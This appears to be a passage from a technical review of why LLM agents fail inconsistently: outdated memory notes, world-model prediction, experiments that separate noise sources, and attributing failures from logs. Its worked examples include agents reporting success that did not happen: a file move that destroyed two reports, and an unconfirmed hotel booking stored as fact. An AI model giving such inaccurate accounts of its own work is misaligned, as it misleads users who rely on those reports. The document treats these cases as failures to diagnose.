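### Old notes with new dates

A date on each note should help an agent decide which to use, but it can also mislead the agent. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested this on four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 300 short scenarios.

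In half of them, an outdated note was the only information available. For example, the model had to book the user's "usual airline", but the user had since changed airlines. The models followed the note in 92% to 100% of cases. This is weak evidence of their judgement, since they had to choose one of three options and couldn't ask the user.

The other scenarios included the correct information. For example, a calendar entry might put a meeting in Room B while an old note gives Room A. The researchers then made the note more convincing in stages, such as by dating it later than the calendar entry. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

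| Model size | Plain old note | Most convincing version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

In a separate experiment that varied four features of the note, a later date raised the share of wrong choices by 26 percentage points for the smallest model and 56 for the largest. A difference of one day was enough to mislead the models. The larger models were better at reading dates, and Hu and Ramachandran suggest that this is why a misleading date affected them more.

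Following the more recent note can be reasonable, because a note from this morning might record a room change that nobody has entered in the calendar. The scenarios rule this out by defining the calendar as correct. In practice, the greater danger is a wrong date. If a memory system rewrites its summary every week and puts the current date on it, a two-year-old fact looks a few days old. The system should store the date someone last confirmed the fact separately from the date it last edited the note.

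Labelling each item with its source and date raised accuracy from 37% to 90% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41% to 95% for the largest. The two smaller models reached only 79% and 72%. Removing the outdated item brought all four to at least 95%. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse.

Models also followed outdated text labeled "document", so the problem isn't specific to memory. All four models are small, and the calendar entry was text in the prompt, not the result of a live tool call, so the experiment doesn't show how often a current commercial agent would make this mistake.

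### Resolving conflicts when a memory is written

An agent is less likely to use an outdated note if the memory system has already marked it as stale or replaced it. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that looks for conflicts whenever it stores new information. A language model extracts possible changes from the latest session, and the system searches for older notes that those changes could affect, including notes under other headings. If the user moves house, for example, it checks the notes about their commute. The model then decides whether to keep each note, mark it as stale, replace it or record that the current value is unknown. Later answers may use only the notes still marked as active.

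With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gain was on false premises, from zero to 76.5%. On open requests, which are closest to how people normally use an assistant, the score rose from 6.3% to only 37.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63.0% on these by reading the whole chat history without a memory system.

CUPMEM needs a fixed list of attributes prepared in advance, so it can miss changes that don't fit the list. It also cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Each scenario contained a single change, whereas a real user might move, change jobs and sell a car in the same month. The test also has no scenarios where nothing changes, so a system would lose no points for marking too many notes as stale.

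A newer system did much better on changes that spread from one attribute to another. *TRACE* (2026) reports overall scores of 91% and 90% in two groups of these scenarios, with about 90% on open requests. CUPMEM averaged 69% on this type of change. Part of the improvement probably comes from the model, because TRACE used Gemini, and another method that used Gemini in the same comparison, "Static", scored 78% and 70%.

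Resolving a conflict early also helps when several agents share a memory. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes a system that records the decision in the shared store, so the next agent doesn't have to resolve the same conflict again. But a wrong decision then affects every agent that reads it. If the system wrongly withdraws the parking note, all later runs will ignore parking.

Sometimes the available evidence can't settle a conflict between memories, and *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) introduces a test made up of such conflicts. For example, a user might have praised a hotel chain in March and complained about it in May after one noisy night. An agent that kept only the latest comment would lose information it needs, so it may do better to keep both and ask the user.

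Another approach is to check the answer after the agent drafts it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a check that lists the draft's premises and labels each one valid, stale or unknown. This works less well for open requests, because a draft may leave out the premises it depends on. For example, a list of hotels with parking may not mention that the agent excluded hotels without it.

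### Imagining the result of an action

Before it acts, an agent can use a language model to predict the result of each possible action. To look several steps ahead, it treats each predicted result as a real observation and predicts the next one from it. Any mistake then stays in the history used for the rest of the plan.

In *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe an agent looking for an apple in a simulated household. It imagined opening the fridge and finding one inside, but there was none. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rate how well 152 runs were going. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.13 with human ratings when it used only the past steps, 0.29 when it also imagined the next steps, and 0.52 when an accurate simulator supplied them. Most of its errors were too optimistic.

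Planning with these flawed predictions still helped. Llama 3.1 70B completed 44.0% of the household tasks with this method and 19.4% without it. One likely reason is that the agent carried out only the first step of a plan, observed the real result and planned again. In one task, it imagined finding a bowl in a drawer but later found the bowl on the second desk.

### Other people's moves

The fridge's contents don't depend on what the agent imagines, and nobody else is moving them. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions in settings where other people also act. One is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets and then reveal them together. Once all the orders are known, the rules fully determine the next board.

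If $h$ is the history, $a$ the agent's action and $b$ the actions of everyone else, the probability of the next observation $o'$ is

$$P(o' \mid h, a) = \sum_b P(b \mid h, a)\, P(o' \mid h, a, b).$$

The first factor is the probability that the others will do $b$, and the second describes how the world responds to all the actions together. To separate the two, the researchers asked models to predict the next board once given everyone's orders and once given only the agent's own. The table shows how often the models predicted the whole board correctly.

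| Model | All orders known | Only the agent's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, 20,000 training examples | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, 320,000 training examples | 93.8% | 24.4% |

With sixteen times as much training data, Qwen3 learned nearly all the rules, but its predictions barely improved when it wasn't given the other players' orders. In rounds where players' moves affected one another, the version trained on more data scored 87.7% with all the orders and 1.9% without the other players' orders.

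Part of this difficulty is that the players themselves are hard to predict. Even DipNet, an earlier program trained on many more human games, predicted orders that led to the right board only 24.7% of the time. GPT-6-Sol's score rose from 7.5% to 11.9% when it was asked to predict the other players' orders first.

Other people's actions matter less to a prediction when the agent's own action largely determines the result. The study also used trading records from Polymarket, a market for bets on future events. Knowing the other traders' orders improved a small Qwen3 model's predictions of price movements by about 22 percentage points when the agent did nothing, but by only about one point when the agent placed a large order.

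Errors build up when a model predicts several rounds in a row. Given every player's orders, the less-trained version of Qwen3 8B predicted the fifth board correctly in 68.8% of cases when it received the true fourth board, but in 13.2% when it worked from its own earlier predictions. The latter is close to the $0.688^5 = 15\%$ expected if every round had the same independent chance of error. Without the other players' orders, no model predicted the fifth board correctly from its own earlier predictions in any of 500 attempts.

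### Plans that look better in simulation

Ni and colleagues also tested plans based on such predictions. DipNet chose the agent's orders for ten rounds, while a language model predicted the board after each round. The researchers then replayed those orders in the real game engine against opponents that DipNet also controlled. They counted a plan as successful if the agent ended with at least as many supply centres, the territories that count towards victory, as it had at the start.

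| Model predicting the board | Orders it knew | Success in simulation | Success in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | Agent's only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Agent's only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | All players' | 55.6% | 50.6% |

When DipNet played directly in the engine and saw the real board each round, it succeeded in 65.0% of games.

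When GPT-6-Sol knew the other players' orders, it was no longer too optimistic, but its plans hardly did any better in the real game. It still made mistakes in applying the rules, and the replayed orders couldn't be changed to fit the actual board. An agent that looked at the board after each round could have corrected some of these mistakes, as the household agent did.

Comparing more plans can make overconfidence worse. Suppose ten plans are all useless and the model is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one. The chance that it overestimates at least one is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%, so an agent that picks the plan with the best prediction will almost always gain less than predicted. In the Diplomacy experiments, when the model received only the agent's orders, the predicted gain of the chosen action rose with the number of options, but the actual gain did not.

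Predictions can vary between runs. In a check of 17 groups of identical prompts at temperature zero, GPT-6-Sol predicted the same changes every time in only three groups, while the trained Qwen3 models did so in all 17. If a model predicts different results for the same move, two runs of a planning agent could choose different actions from the same position.

Ni and colleagues recommend that agents plan for a range of possible moves by others instead of one predicted move. The Lisbon agent could keep Hotel B as a backup in case someone else takes the last room at Hotel A.

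### Mistaking a failed action for a success

After acting, an agent can also rely on its prediction that a command worked and continue without checking the result. In the failed clicks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the unchanged screen showed the failure, but sometimes a tool gives no sign that anything is wrong.

Suppose an agent has to move three reports into a new folder called "archive". It creates the folder, but its later commands run in a different directory, where no such folder exists. On Linux, moving the first report to "archive" therefore renames it "archive". Moving the second report overwrites the first, and moving the third overwrites the second. By default, none of these commands produces an error. The agent tells the user that all three reports are in the archive, but only the third still exists.

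Each command worked as defined. The agent was wrong about where the folder was, and repeating the run from the same starting point could destroy the same two files again. Listing the destination's contents after the first move would have revealed the problem before any data was lost. The agent could also use an option that prevents the command from overwriting files.

A booking can also fail without the agent noticing. A tool may return "request received" before the hotel has accepted the reservation. If the agent treats this as a confirmation and stores the note "room booked at Hotel A", the note is false from the start. A later session may then rely on it to arrange an airport transfer. The scaffold can prevent this by looking up the reservation in the hotel's system and storing the note only if the reservation exists.

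## Which experiments separate the four sources?

An agent that books the wrong hotel in four runs out of ten might be splitting its probability between two hotels, losing rooms to other customers or relying on an old cancellation rule. The failure rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Someone who can run the agent many times can find the cause by changing one condition at a time, keeping the others constant, and comparing the results.

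The experiments start from a frozen environment, where the same call in the same state always gets the same reply. For the Lisbon task, this could be a simulated booking site with saved listings, a fixed date and no other customers. The operator restores the agent's memory before each run and keeps the model version, instructions and settings the same. The table shows the expected results of five tests if only one source is active.

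| Test | Sampling randomness | Inference nondeterminism | Changing environment | Outdated or wrong knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same input with the environment frozen | Runs differ | Runs differ | Runs match | Every run makes the same error |
| Repeat with deterministic inference | Runs match once they share a seed | Runs match only with batch-invariant routines | Runs match | The error remains |
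| Unfreeze the environment | No new differences | No new differences | New differences follow the events | The error remains |
| Supply the current fact | Little change | Little change | Little change | The error disappears |
| Wait a month and repeat | Same spread | Same spread, if the servers are unchanged | Same spread, if events are as frequent | Same in the frozen copy, perhaps worse on the live site |

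### The tests in order

**Repeating the task with the environment frozen** rules out environmental changes as a cause of variation between runs. If the runs still differ, the cause must be sampling or inference nondeterminism. If they all succeed, failures on the live site probably come from changes there. If they all make the same mistake, the cause could be a false belief, but it could also be an unclear request, a faulty tool or a task too hard for the model. Twenty runs are enough for a first look, although twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

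The saved copy has to date from after the hotel chain changed its rule. In an older copy, booking Hotel C would be correct, and the test would miss the outdated belief.

An operator with a private server can repeat the runs with deterministic inference by combining the frozen environment with batch-invariant routines. Runs with the same seed should then match exactly. If they don't, something in the scaffold or environment is still varying, and the operator has to find it before going on. Giving each run its own seed then isolates the effect of sampling. Going back to the ordinary routines with one shared seed isolates the effect of inference nondeterminism.

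Setting the temperature to zero also removes the random draws, but it can change how well the agent works, as it did for DeepSWE-preview. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that lowering the temperature changes the expected score, while fixing the seed does not. The operator should repeat the comparison with many seeds.

Customers of a hosted model usually can't run this test. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that output still varied with a fixed seed passed to the model provider. In that case, an experiment can measure the combined effect of sampling and inference nondeterminism, but not each separately.

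**Varying the environment.** On a live site, no two runs meet exactly the same sequence of events. A simulator can repeat one schedule of events across many runs, but it needs a rule for applying that schedule when the runs take different steps. If the schedule makes the third tool call fail, that call might be a search in one run and a payment in another. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) instead ties each random event to the tool, the item and the number of times the agent has made that request. If the first availability check on Hotel A fails under a given schedule, it fails in every run under that schedule that makes the check, regardless of how many other steps came before it.

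The operator then compares runs under the same schedule with runs under different ones. If the results vary mostly between schedules, events are the main cause. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for game-playing agents that are not language models. When alternative continuations of a game shared the same random events, the spread of their results fell by about 69%, even though the agents still sampled their own actions.

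The operator can **supply the current fact** by adding a line to the prompt saying that Hotel C's standard rate no longer allows free cancellation. If the failures stop, the missing fact was probably their cause. But any added text can change the agent's choice when two options are nearly tied, and a line about cancellation might lead the agent to read every hotel's terms. A control group should therefore get a similar line that is irrelevant to the decision, such as the hotel's new check-in time.

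In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) had models sort information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals before making a decision, which made repeated answers more alike. They estimated that about 45% of the improvement came from the added structure and the rest from the three categories.

If supplying the fact doesn't help, the agent may have ignored it, so the operator has to check the trajectories. The test also finds only beliefs that someone has thought to question.

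**Repeating the runs after a month**, on both the frozen copy and the live site, can show what has changed. If results on the frozen copy have changed by more than chance would explain, the model, the servers or the scaffold must have changed. If only the live results are worse, the world has changed, and giving the agent current facts again can show whether a newly outdated belief is the cause.

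The operator also needs to know that the model has not changed. Abraham and Bucknall (*Silent Updates*, 2026) note that setting a seed or a temperature of zero limits variation only while the provider keeps serving the same snapshot of the model. All nine providers they examined offered versioned names, but only five documented names that stay with one fixed snapshot, and only two published a list of which snapshot each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" available from May 2024 while changing which version of its model the name referred to several times.

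### Variance within and between conditions

These tests can also show how much of the variation comes from a change in conditions. Let $Y$ be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, let $C$ be the condition the run took place in, and let $m(C)$ be the success rate in that condition. If $\mu$ is the overall success rate, each result's distance from it has two parts:

$$Y - \mu = \big(Y - m(C)\big) + \big(m(C) - \mu\big)$$

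The variance is the average square of this distance. Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The product averages zero, because within any one condition the second bracket is constant and the first averages zero. This leaves

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid C)]}_{\text{within conditions}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid C])}_{\text{between conditions}}.$$

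Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs in a static environment and 50% in a changing one, and half of its runs take place in each. The overall success rate is 0.7, so the total variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ within the static environment and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ within the changing one, for an average of 0.17. Each environment's success rate differs from the overall rate by 0.2, so the variance between environments is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The difference between environments therefore accounts for $0.04 / 0.21$, or about 19%, of the total variance.

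The 19% figure may understate how much of the variation changes in the environment cause, because the changing environment produces different events from run to run, and those differences count as variation within it. For example, a rival might take the last room in half of the changing environment's runs. If the agent succeeds in 10% of those runs and 90% of the rest, the same rate as in the static environment, its average is still 50%. But if the operator treats runs with and without the rival as separate conditions, the variance within conditions falls to 0.09 and the variance between them rises to 0.12, so events now explain 57% of the same total.

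How much variance an experiment attributes to each source depends on which conditions the experimenter records and holds fixed. A study that only distinguishes "static" from "changing" environments will usually underestimate the environment's effect.

### What studies have measured

Sakib measured the effect of individual schedules on a small tool-using agent, Qwen3.5-2B. The agent handled customer orders and refunds in a simulated back office where about a quarter of eligible tool calls went wrong. The faults included temporary errors, lasting outages and outdated readings. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight schedules and ran the agent eight times under each.

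The eight success rates for a task would vary somewhat even if the schedule made no difference, because each comes from only eight runs. Sakib's method subtracts that expected chance variation and attributes the rest to the environment:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{env}} = \text{variance of the eight averages} - \frac{\text{variance within schedules}}{8}$$

Schedules accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance in results before training and 44% to 53% afterwards. Training may have raised the environment's share simply by making the agent's own behaviour steadier. Because Sakib chose the mix of faults to give the environment a noticeable effect, these percentages don't apply to agents in general.

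Most other studies split the variance differently. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues compared variation between questions with variation between runs of the same question. On the hardest GAIA questions, with 64 runs each and web search available, differences between runs made up 70% of the variance for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-5. GPT-4o answered 6.6% of these questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 44.2%. The differences between runs combine the effects of sampling, inference nondeterminism, changing search results and inconsistent grading, so they don't show which source matters most.

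Hägele and colleagues split models' errors into bias and variance, and found that variance made up a larger share as models reasoned longer and took more actions. That share wasn't consistently smaller in more capable models.

Lee and Park tested a model without tools and found that its choices hardly varied when they held fixed the information it used to decide. They conclude that most instability over several turns comes from how the model builds up that information. The same may be true of agents, whose histories diverge as they work, but the study used only written decision problems for Korean students.

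### Testing knowledge and the environment together

The operator can vary the agent's knowledge and the environment in the same experiment. Suppose the agent from the earlier example had current facts, and that in a second group of runs without those facts it succeeds 60% of the time in the static environment and 30% in the changing one.

| | Static environment | Changing environment |
|---|---|---|
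| **With current facts** | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Without current facts** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Current facts raise the success rate by 30 percentage points in the static environment and 20 in the changing one, or 25 on average. Changes in the environment lower the success rate by 40 points for agents with current facts and 30 for agents without them, or 35 on average. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of current facts, $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$, or 10 points. In this example, current facts help less when the environment changes, because an agent that knows the cancellation rule can still lose the room.

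The interaction looks different in relative terms. Without current facts, the agent loses a third of its successes in the static environment and 40% in the changing one, so by this measure missing knowledge seems to do more harm when the environment changes. Both calculations are correct, so a report of an interaction has to include all four success rates.

If a quarter of the runs fall in each cell, the total variance is 0.2444. Variance within the cells accounts for 0.1975 of this. The environment accounts for 0.0306, knowledge for 0.0156 and their interaction for 0.0006.

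Knowledge contributes to the variance in this split only because the experimenter mixed agents with and without current facts. In ordinary repeated runs, every agent has the same outdated fact, so knowledge adds no variance. The outdated belief still lowers the average, but to measure by how much, the operator has to change the belief and compare the results, not just repeat runs of the same agent.

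However, in the table's static environment, the variance is larger without current facts (0.24) than with them (0.09). Sampling may determine which runs look up the rule, so this difference doesn't show that the belief varies.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A common rule gives the number of runs needed in each group to detect a difference $\delta$ between two success rates near $p$:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

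The 16 is a rounded value that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a ten-point difference around a success rate of 70%, the rule gives $16 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 / 0.1^2 = 336$ runs per group. Detecting a five-point difference takes four times as many, or 1,344. Detecting the 40-point gap between the static and changing environments takes only 21.

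Interactions are harder to detect because they combine the uncertainty of four success rates. Detecting an interaction of ten points takes about 672 runs in each cell, or nearly 2,700 in total. An operator with fewer runs can still look for large effects, but shouldn't take a failure to find an interaction as evidence that there is none.

Bjarnason and colleagues made a similar calculation for whole tests. In their coding experiments, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of the 500-task test for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. The calculation accounts for chance differences between runs on those 500 tasks, but not for the choice of tasks.

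### Why one task can't stand for many

If all 336 runs repeated the Lisbon task, they would give a good estimate of how an agent handles that booking. Repeating it more times wouldn't show how the agent handles other bookings, which might have no near-tie, no rival and no recent rule change.

For $n$ tasks with $T$ runs each, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives the variance of the average score as

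$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of the same task. With one task, extra runs shrink only the second term. With a fixed budget of 400 runs, the second term is the same however the operator divides them, so using as many tasks as possible minimizes the standard error. If $\sigma_b^2$ is five times $\sigma_w^2$, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with forty runs each.

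That ratio of five is higher than any the study measured. Variation between questions ranged from less than half to about 3.4 times the variation between runs. The advice still holds, since even at the low end of that range 100 tasks reduce the standard error by about 61%. But separating the sources also requires several runs per task, so an operator can't reduce $T$ to one.

Both groups in a comparison should attempt the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Wang gives an example with 164 programming problems and two models that each solve about half of them. If the models' overall scores are compared without pairing the results by problem, they must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing them after averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between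 2 and 4.

The tasks should vary in their kinds of difficulty as well as their subject. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of assistant agents, the kinds of difficulty in a task explained 18.6% of the variation between cases for high-performing models, while the area of application explained 9.6%. Testing an agent on fifty short email drafts would reveal little about how it handles an email task with corrupted data and a conflicting calendar.

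### Other causes that can imitate the four sources

**Ambiguous instructions.** When a request has more than one reading, the operator can state the missing detail and repeat the frozen test. If the differences disappear, ambiguity was a necessary part of the cause. Each wording needs several runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) used one run per version, so its estimate of sensitivity to wording also includes any ordinary variation between runs. Conversely, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between reruns of one prompt on one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

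Many current models no longer let developers set the temperature, so an operator can't switch off sampling in them. Other settings can change unnoticed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium reasoning effort by default, while Claude Fable 5.2 uses high. An experiment that switches between these two models without setting the effort therefore changes both the model and the effort.

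Providers sometimes update models without notice. If all the control runs take place on Monday and all the test runs on Tuesday, an update on Monday night can look like an effect of the experiment. Alternating control and test runs exposes both groups to any update. Operators can also watch for changes directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a monitor that requested a single token every hour and compared its probabilities with earlier ones. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 model services. For providers that don't return probabilities, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compares answers to a fixed set of ordinary prompts.

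A scaffold may cache a model's reply and return it when the same request comes again. All runs then match because the model ran only once. A web tool may likewise return a saved page, so the agent misses price changes in a supposedly live environment. The operator should switch off both kinds of cache. Adding a random word to each request would also avoid a stored reply, but the runs would no longer have the same input.

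The environment can't be frozen when it includes a simulated user, such as the language model that plays the customer in τ-bench. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. When the simulated user strayed from its assigned goal, the agent's success rate was about 52 points lower. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a difference of nearly nine points for a GPT-4o agent when the simulated customer changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5.

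Scripted replies remove this variation, but a script has no answer to a question its author didn't expect. Tests with simulated users may also miss variation that real customers would cause. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks and found the simulated users more uniform and more cooperative.

If a grader wrongly fails 10% of correct runs at random, a perfectly reliable agent run eight times per task will look inconsistent on most tasks. The probability of at least one false failure in eight correct runs is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. Sakib introduced this error deliberately and found mixed grades in 55.8% of the groups of eight in which every run was correct.

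If the grader's errors are independent of the agent's variation, the two variances add up. The operator can then estimate the grader's variance by regrading finished runs and subtract it from the total. For GPT-5.4 in *MM-ToolSandBox*, this gives $1.21^2 - 0.95^2 = 0.56$, or a standard deviation of about 0.75 points for everything except the judge. For Kimi 2.6, the same subtraction gives a negative variance, which is impossible. With only three repeats of each kind, the estimates are too rough to separate the judge's variation from the agent's. Regrading also can't detect a mistake that the grader makes every time. Finding one requires comparing the grades with human judgments or a known correct result.

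### When two sources act together

Some failures require two sources at once. Suppose the Lisbon agent normally books a free room 30 seconds after seeing it, but in 30% of runs it samples a detour, such as reading hotel reviews, and takes five minutes. If the room sells after ten minutes on average, the agent loses it in 4.9% of the quick runs and 39.3% of the slow ones, or 15.2% overall.

Freezing the environment would prevent all of these failures, a reduction of 15.2 points. Preventing the detour would lower the rate to 4.9%, a reduction of 10.3 points. The two reductions add up to 25.5 points, far more than the total failure rate, because most of the failures need both the detour and the rival customer. An operator who tested only one remedy would credit it with preventing failures that the other could also have prevented. A test in a frozen environment would not reveal the problem, because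 the detour does no harm when rooms can't sell out.

Sakib's split has the same problem. It attributes to the agent everything that the schedule alone doesn't explain, including cases where the agent survives a fault in some runs because it happens to retry.

*ContractBench* (2026) provides some evidence that timing and sampling interact. Its tests use a simulated clock, with information that expires and limits on how often an agent can call a tool. Repeated runs, usually three, agreed for 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs. Most of the disagreement came from eight tasks, in which the agent had to decide when to act under tight time or rate limits. The agreement elsewhere doesn't prove that those agents behaved identically, since an agent with a 95% chance of success on each run would get the same result in all three runs 86% of the time.

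## Can one past failure be traced to its source?

Tests over many runs can show how often each source makes an agent fail, but a customer who has just paid for the wrong hotel wants to know why the agent failed this time. The investigator has one finished run and its log, and the original conditions are gone. How much they can find out depends on what the log contains and whether they can rerun parts of the task.

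### What the log has to contain

To rerun a step, an investigator needs everything that went into it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, borrows a rule from older debugging tools, which is to record every input that could come out differently next time and let ordinary software recompute the rest. For the Lisbon agent, such a log would contain the following:

| Record | Use in the investigation |
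|---|---|
| The exact text of every request to the model, including standing instructions and retrieved notes, and the exact output | Shows which facts the agent had, and lets the investigator repeat the request |
| Model version, scaffold version, temperature, top-p, seed and reasoning effort | Shows whether sampling was on and whether the same model is still available |
| The probabilities of the most likely tokens, if the provider returns them | Shows whether the choice of hotel was a near-tie |
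| Every tool call and result, with times | Shows how old a price was when the agent relied on it |
| The state of the environment, including listings, stored memory and any random-number generators | Lets the investigator restart from the middle of the run |

A transcript of the visible conversation can't replace the exact requests sent to the model, because the two can differ. A bug in Claude Code, for example, deleted the model's older reasoning from the requests at every turn, while users still saw their whole conversation.

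### How well models read logs

Some failures can be traced without rerunning the agent. If the search shows Hotel A as free at 14:02:01 and the booking tool returns it as full at 14:02:31, the log records a change outside the agent. If the agent booked Hotel C without opening its terms, and an archived copy of those terms rules out free cancellation, the agent acted on a wrong assumption it hadn't checked. But if the agent chose Hotel B at temperature 1, the log shows whether B had a probability of 49.9% or 2% only if it includes the probabilities.

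Longer logs are much harder to read, so researchers have tried using language models to read them. In the usual test, a model has to find the decisive step in each failed run, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Annotators have already marked this step. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, has 184 failed runs by teams of agents. According to Shah, the best accuracy on it was only about 14%.

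Scores have risen since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map how each step used the results of earlier ones before identifying the step that caused the failure. The method found the right step in up to 52.7% of the Who&When runs, the highest figure so far for the whole set. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached 45% to 47% by selecting the steps that fed into the final result. It also used LongRCA, a newer test whose 1,140 runs average 156 steps. The table shows both studies' results, with ranges across models.

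| Test | Model reads the whole log at once | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 10–28% | 45–53% |
| LongRCA | about 1% | 22–24% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 68–72% | 76–80% |

The high scores on Who&When Pro probably reflect how its designers created the failures. They inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This gives a reliable label, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself. On Who&When, Luo and colleagues also gave the models the correct answer to the failed task, which an investigator may not have.

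More capable models help less than one might expect. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models directly which step caused the failure. The models were right for 43% to 52% of short logs and 25% to 39% of long ones. In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried their method with five models and found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy at this task.

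Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain information that their answers leave out. Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14% of short logs, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations found it in 48%. The classifier learned from labelled runs, so it may partly have learned where in a run mistakes tend to fall, which can be a useful clue by itself. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend reporting every score as a gain over a rule based only on a step's position.

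Even a perfect reader of a log would see only what did happen, while the decisive step is defined by what would have happened after a correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, therefore argue that a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to change the suspected cause and run the agent again.

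### Redrawing one step

Shah's Causal Agent Replay does this for one recorded run. The investigator first writes a rule that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a booking the user can't cancel and 0 for anything else. The software then goes through the following procedure for each step $k$:

1. It restores the history before step $k$, with all earlier actions as recorded.
2. It asks the same model for a new action at step $k$, with the same settings.
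3. It lets the agent continue from there to the end.
4. It repeats this many times, calculates the share of bad outcomes and compares it with the original run.

Suppose the Lisbon agent searched for hotels, compared prices, booked Hotel C and told the user that the booking was refundable. This is the agent from the earlier example, which opens Hotel C's terms after the search in 60% of runs and books the hotel only in the other 40%, as it did here. With enough reruns, the results would be:

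| Redrawn step | Bad bookings | Change from the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for hotels | 40% | −60 points |
| 2. Compare prices without opening the terms | 40% | −60 points |
| 3. Book Hotel C | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Report to the user | 100% | 0 |

Redrawing the search helps as much as redrawing step 2, even though the search did nothing wrong, because the agent also makes all its later choices again, including whether to open the terms. The size of the effect therefore can't identify the cause. Shah instead picks the last step whose effect is clearly different from zero. Here that is step 2, because redrawing later steps no longer prevents the failure. The rule doesn't pick step 3, which carried out the harmful booking but only followed from the earlier choice.

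The step identified as the last one with a clear effect depends partly on the number of reruns. If the agent would pick another hotel at step 3 in 2% of draws, twenty reruns would probably all end in a bad booking, and the method would select step 2. A thousand reruns would produce about twenty good outcomes, enough to make the small effect clear, and the method would select step 3. An investigator should therefore look at the whole table as well as the selected step.

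### Mistakes that only do harm together

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. Suppose a bad booking happens only if the agent skips the terms and later doesn't ask the user to confirm. If the software redraws either choice, that choice has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the other.

The run always fails when both recorded mistakes are kept. Redrawing either one while keeping the other lowers the failure rate to 30%, so each mistake seems responsible for 70 percentage points. Those add up to 140 points, but redrawing both lowers the rate by only 91 points, from 100% to 9%.

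Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoid this double counting. Let $v(S)$ be the failure rate when the software keeps the recorded actions in the set $S$ and redraws the rest. The value for the first mistake is its average contribution over both orders in which the two can be added:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big) + \big(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big)\Big]$$

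$$= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

The second mistake gets the same value, and the two add up to 0.91. With twenty steps there are over a million possible sets, so Shah's software estimates the values from a random sample of orders.

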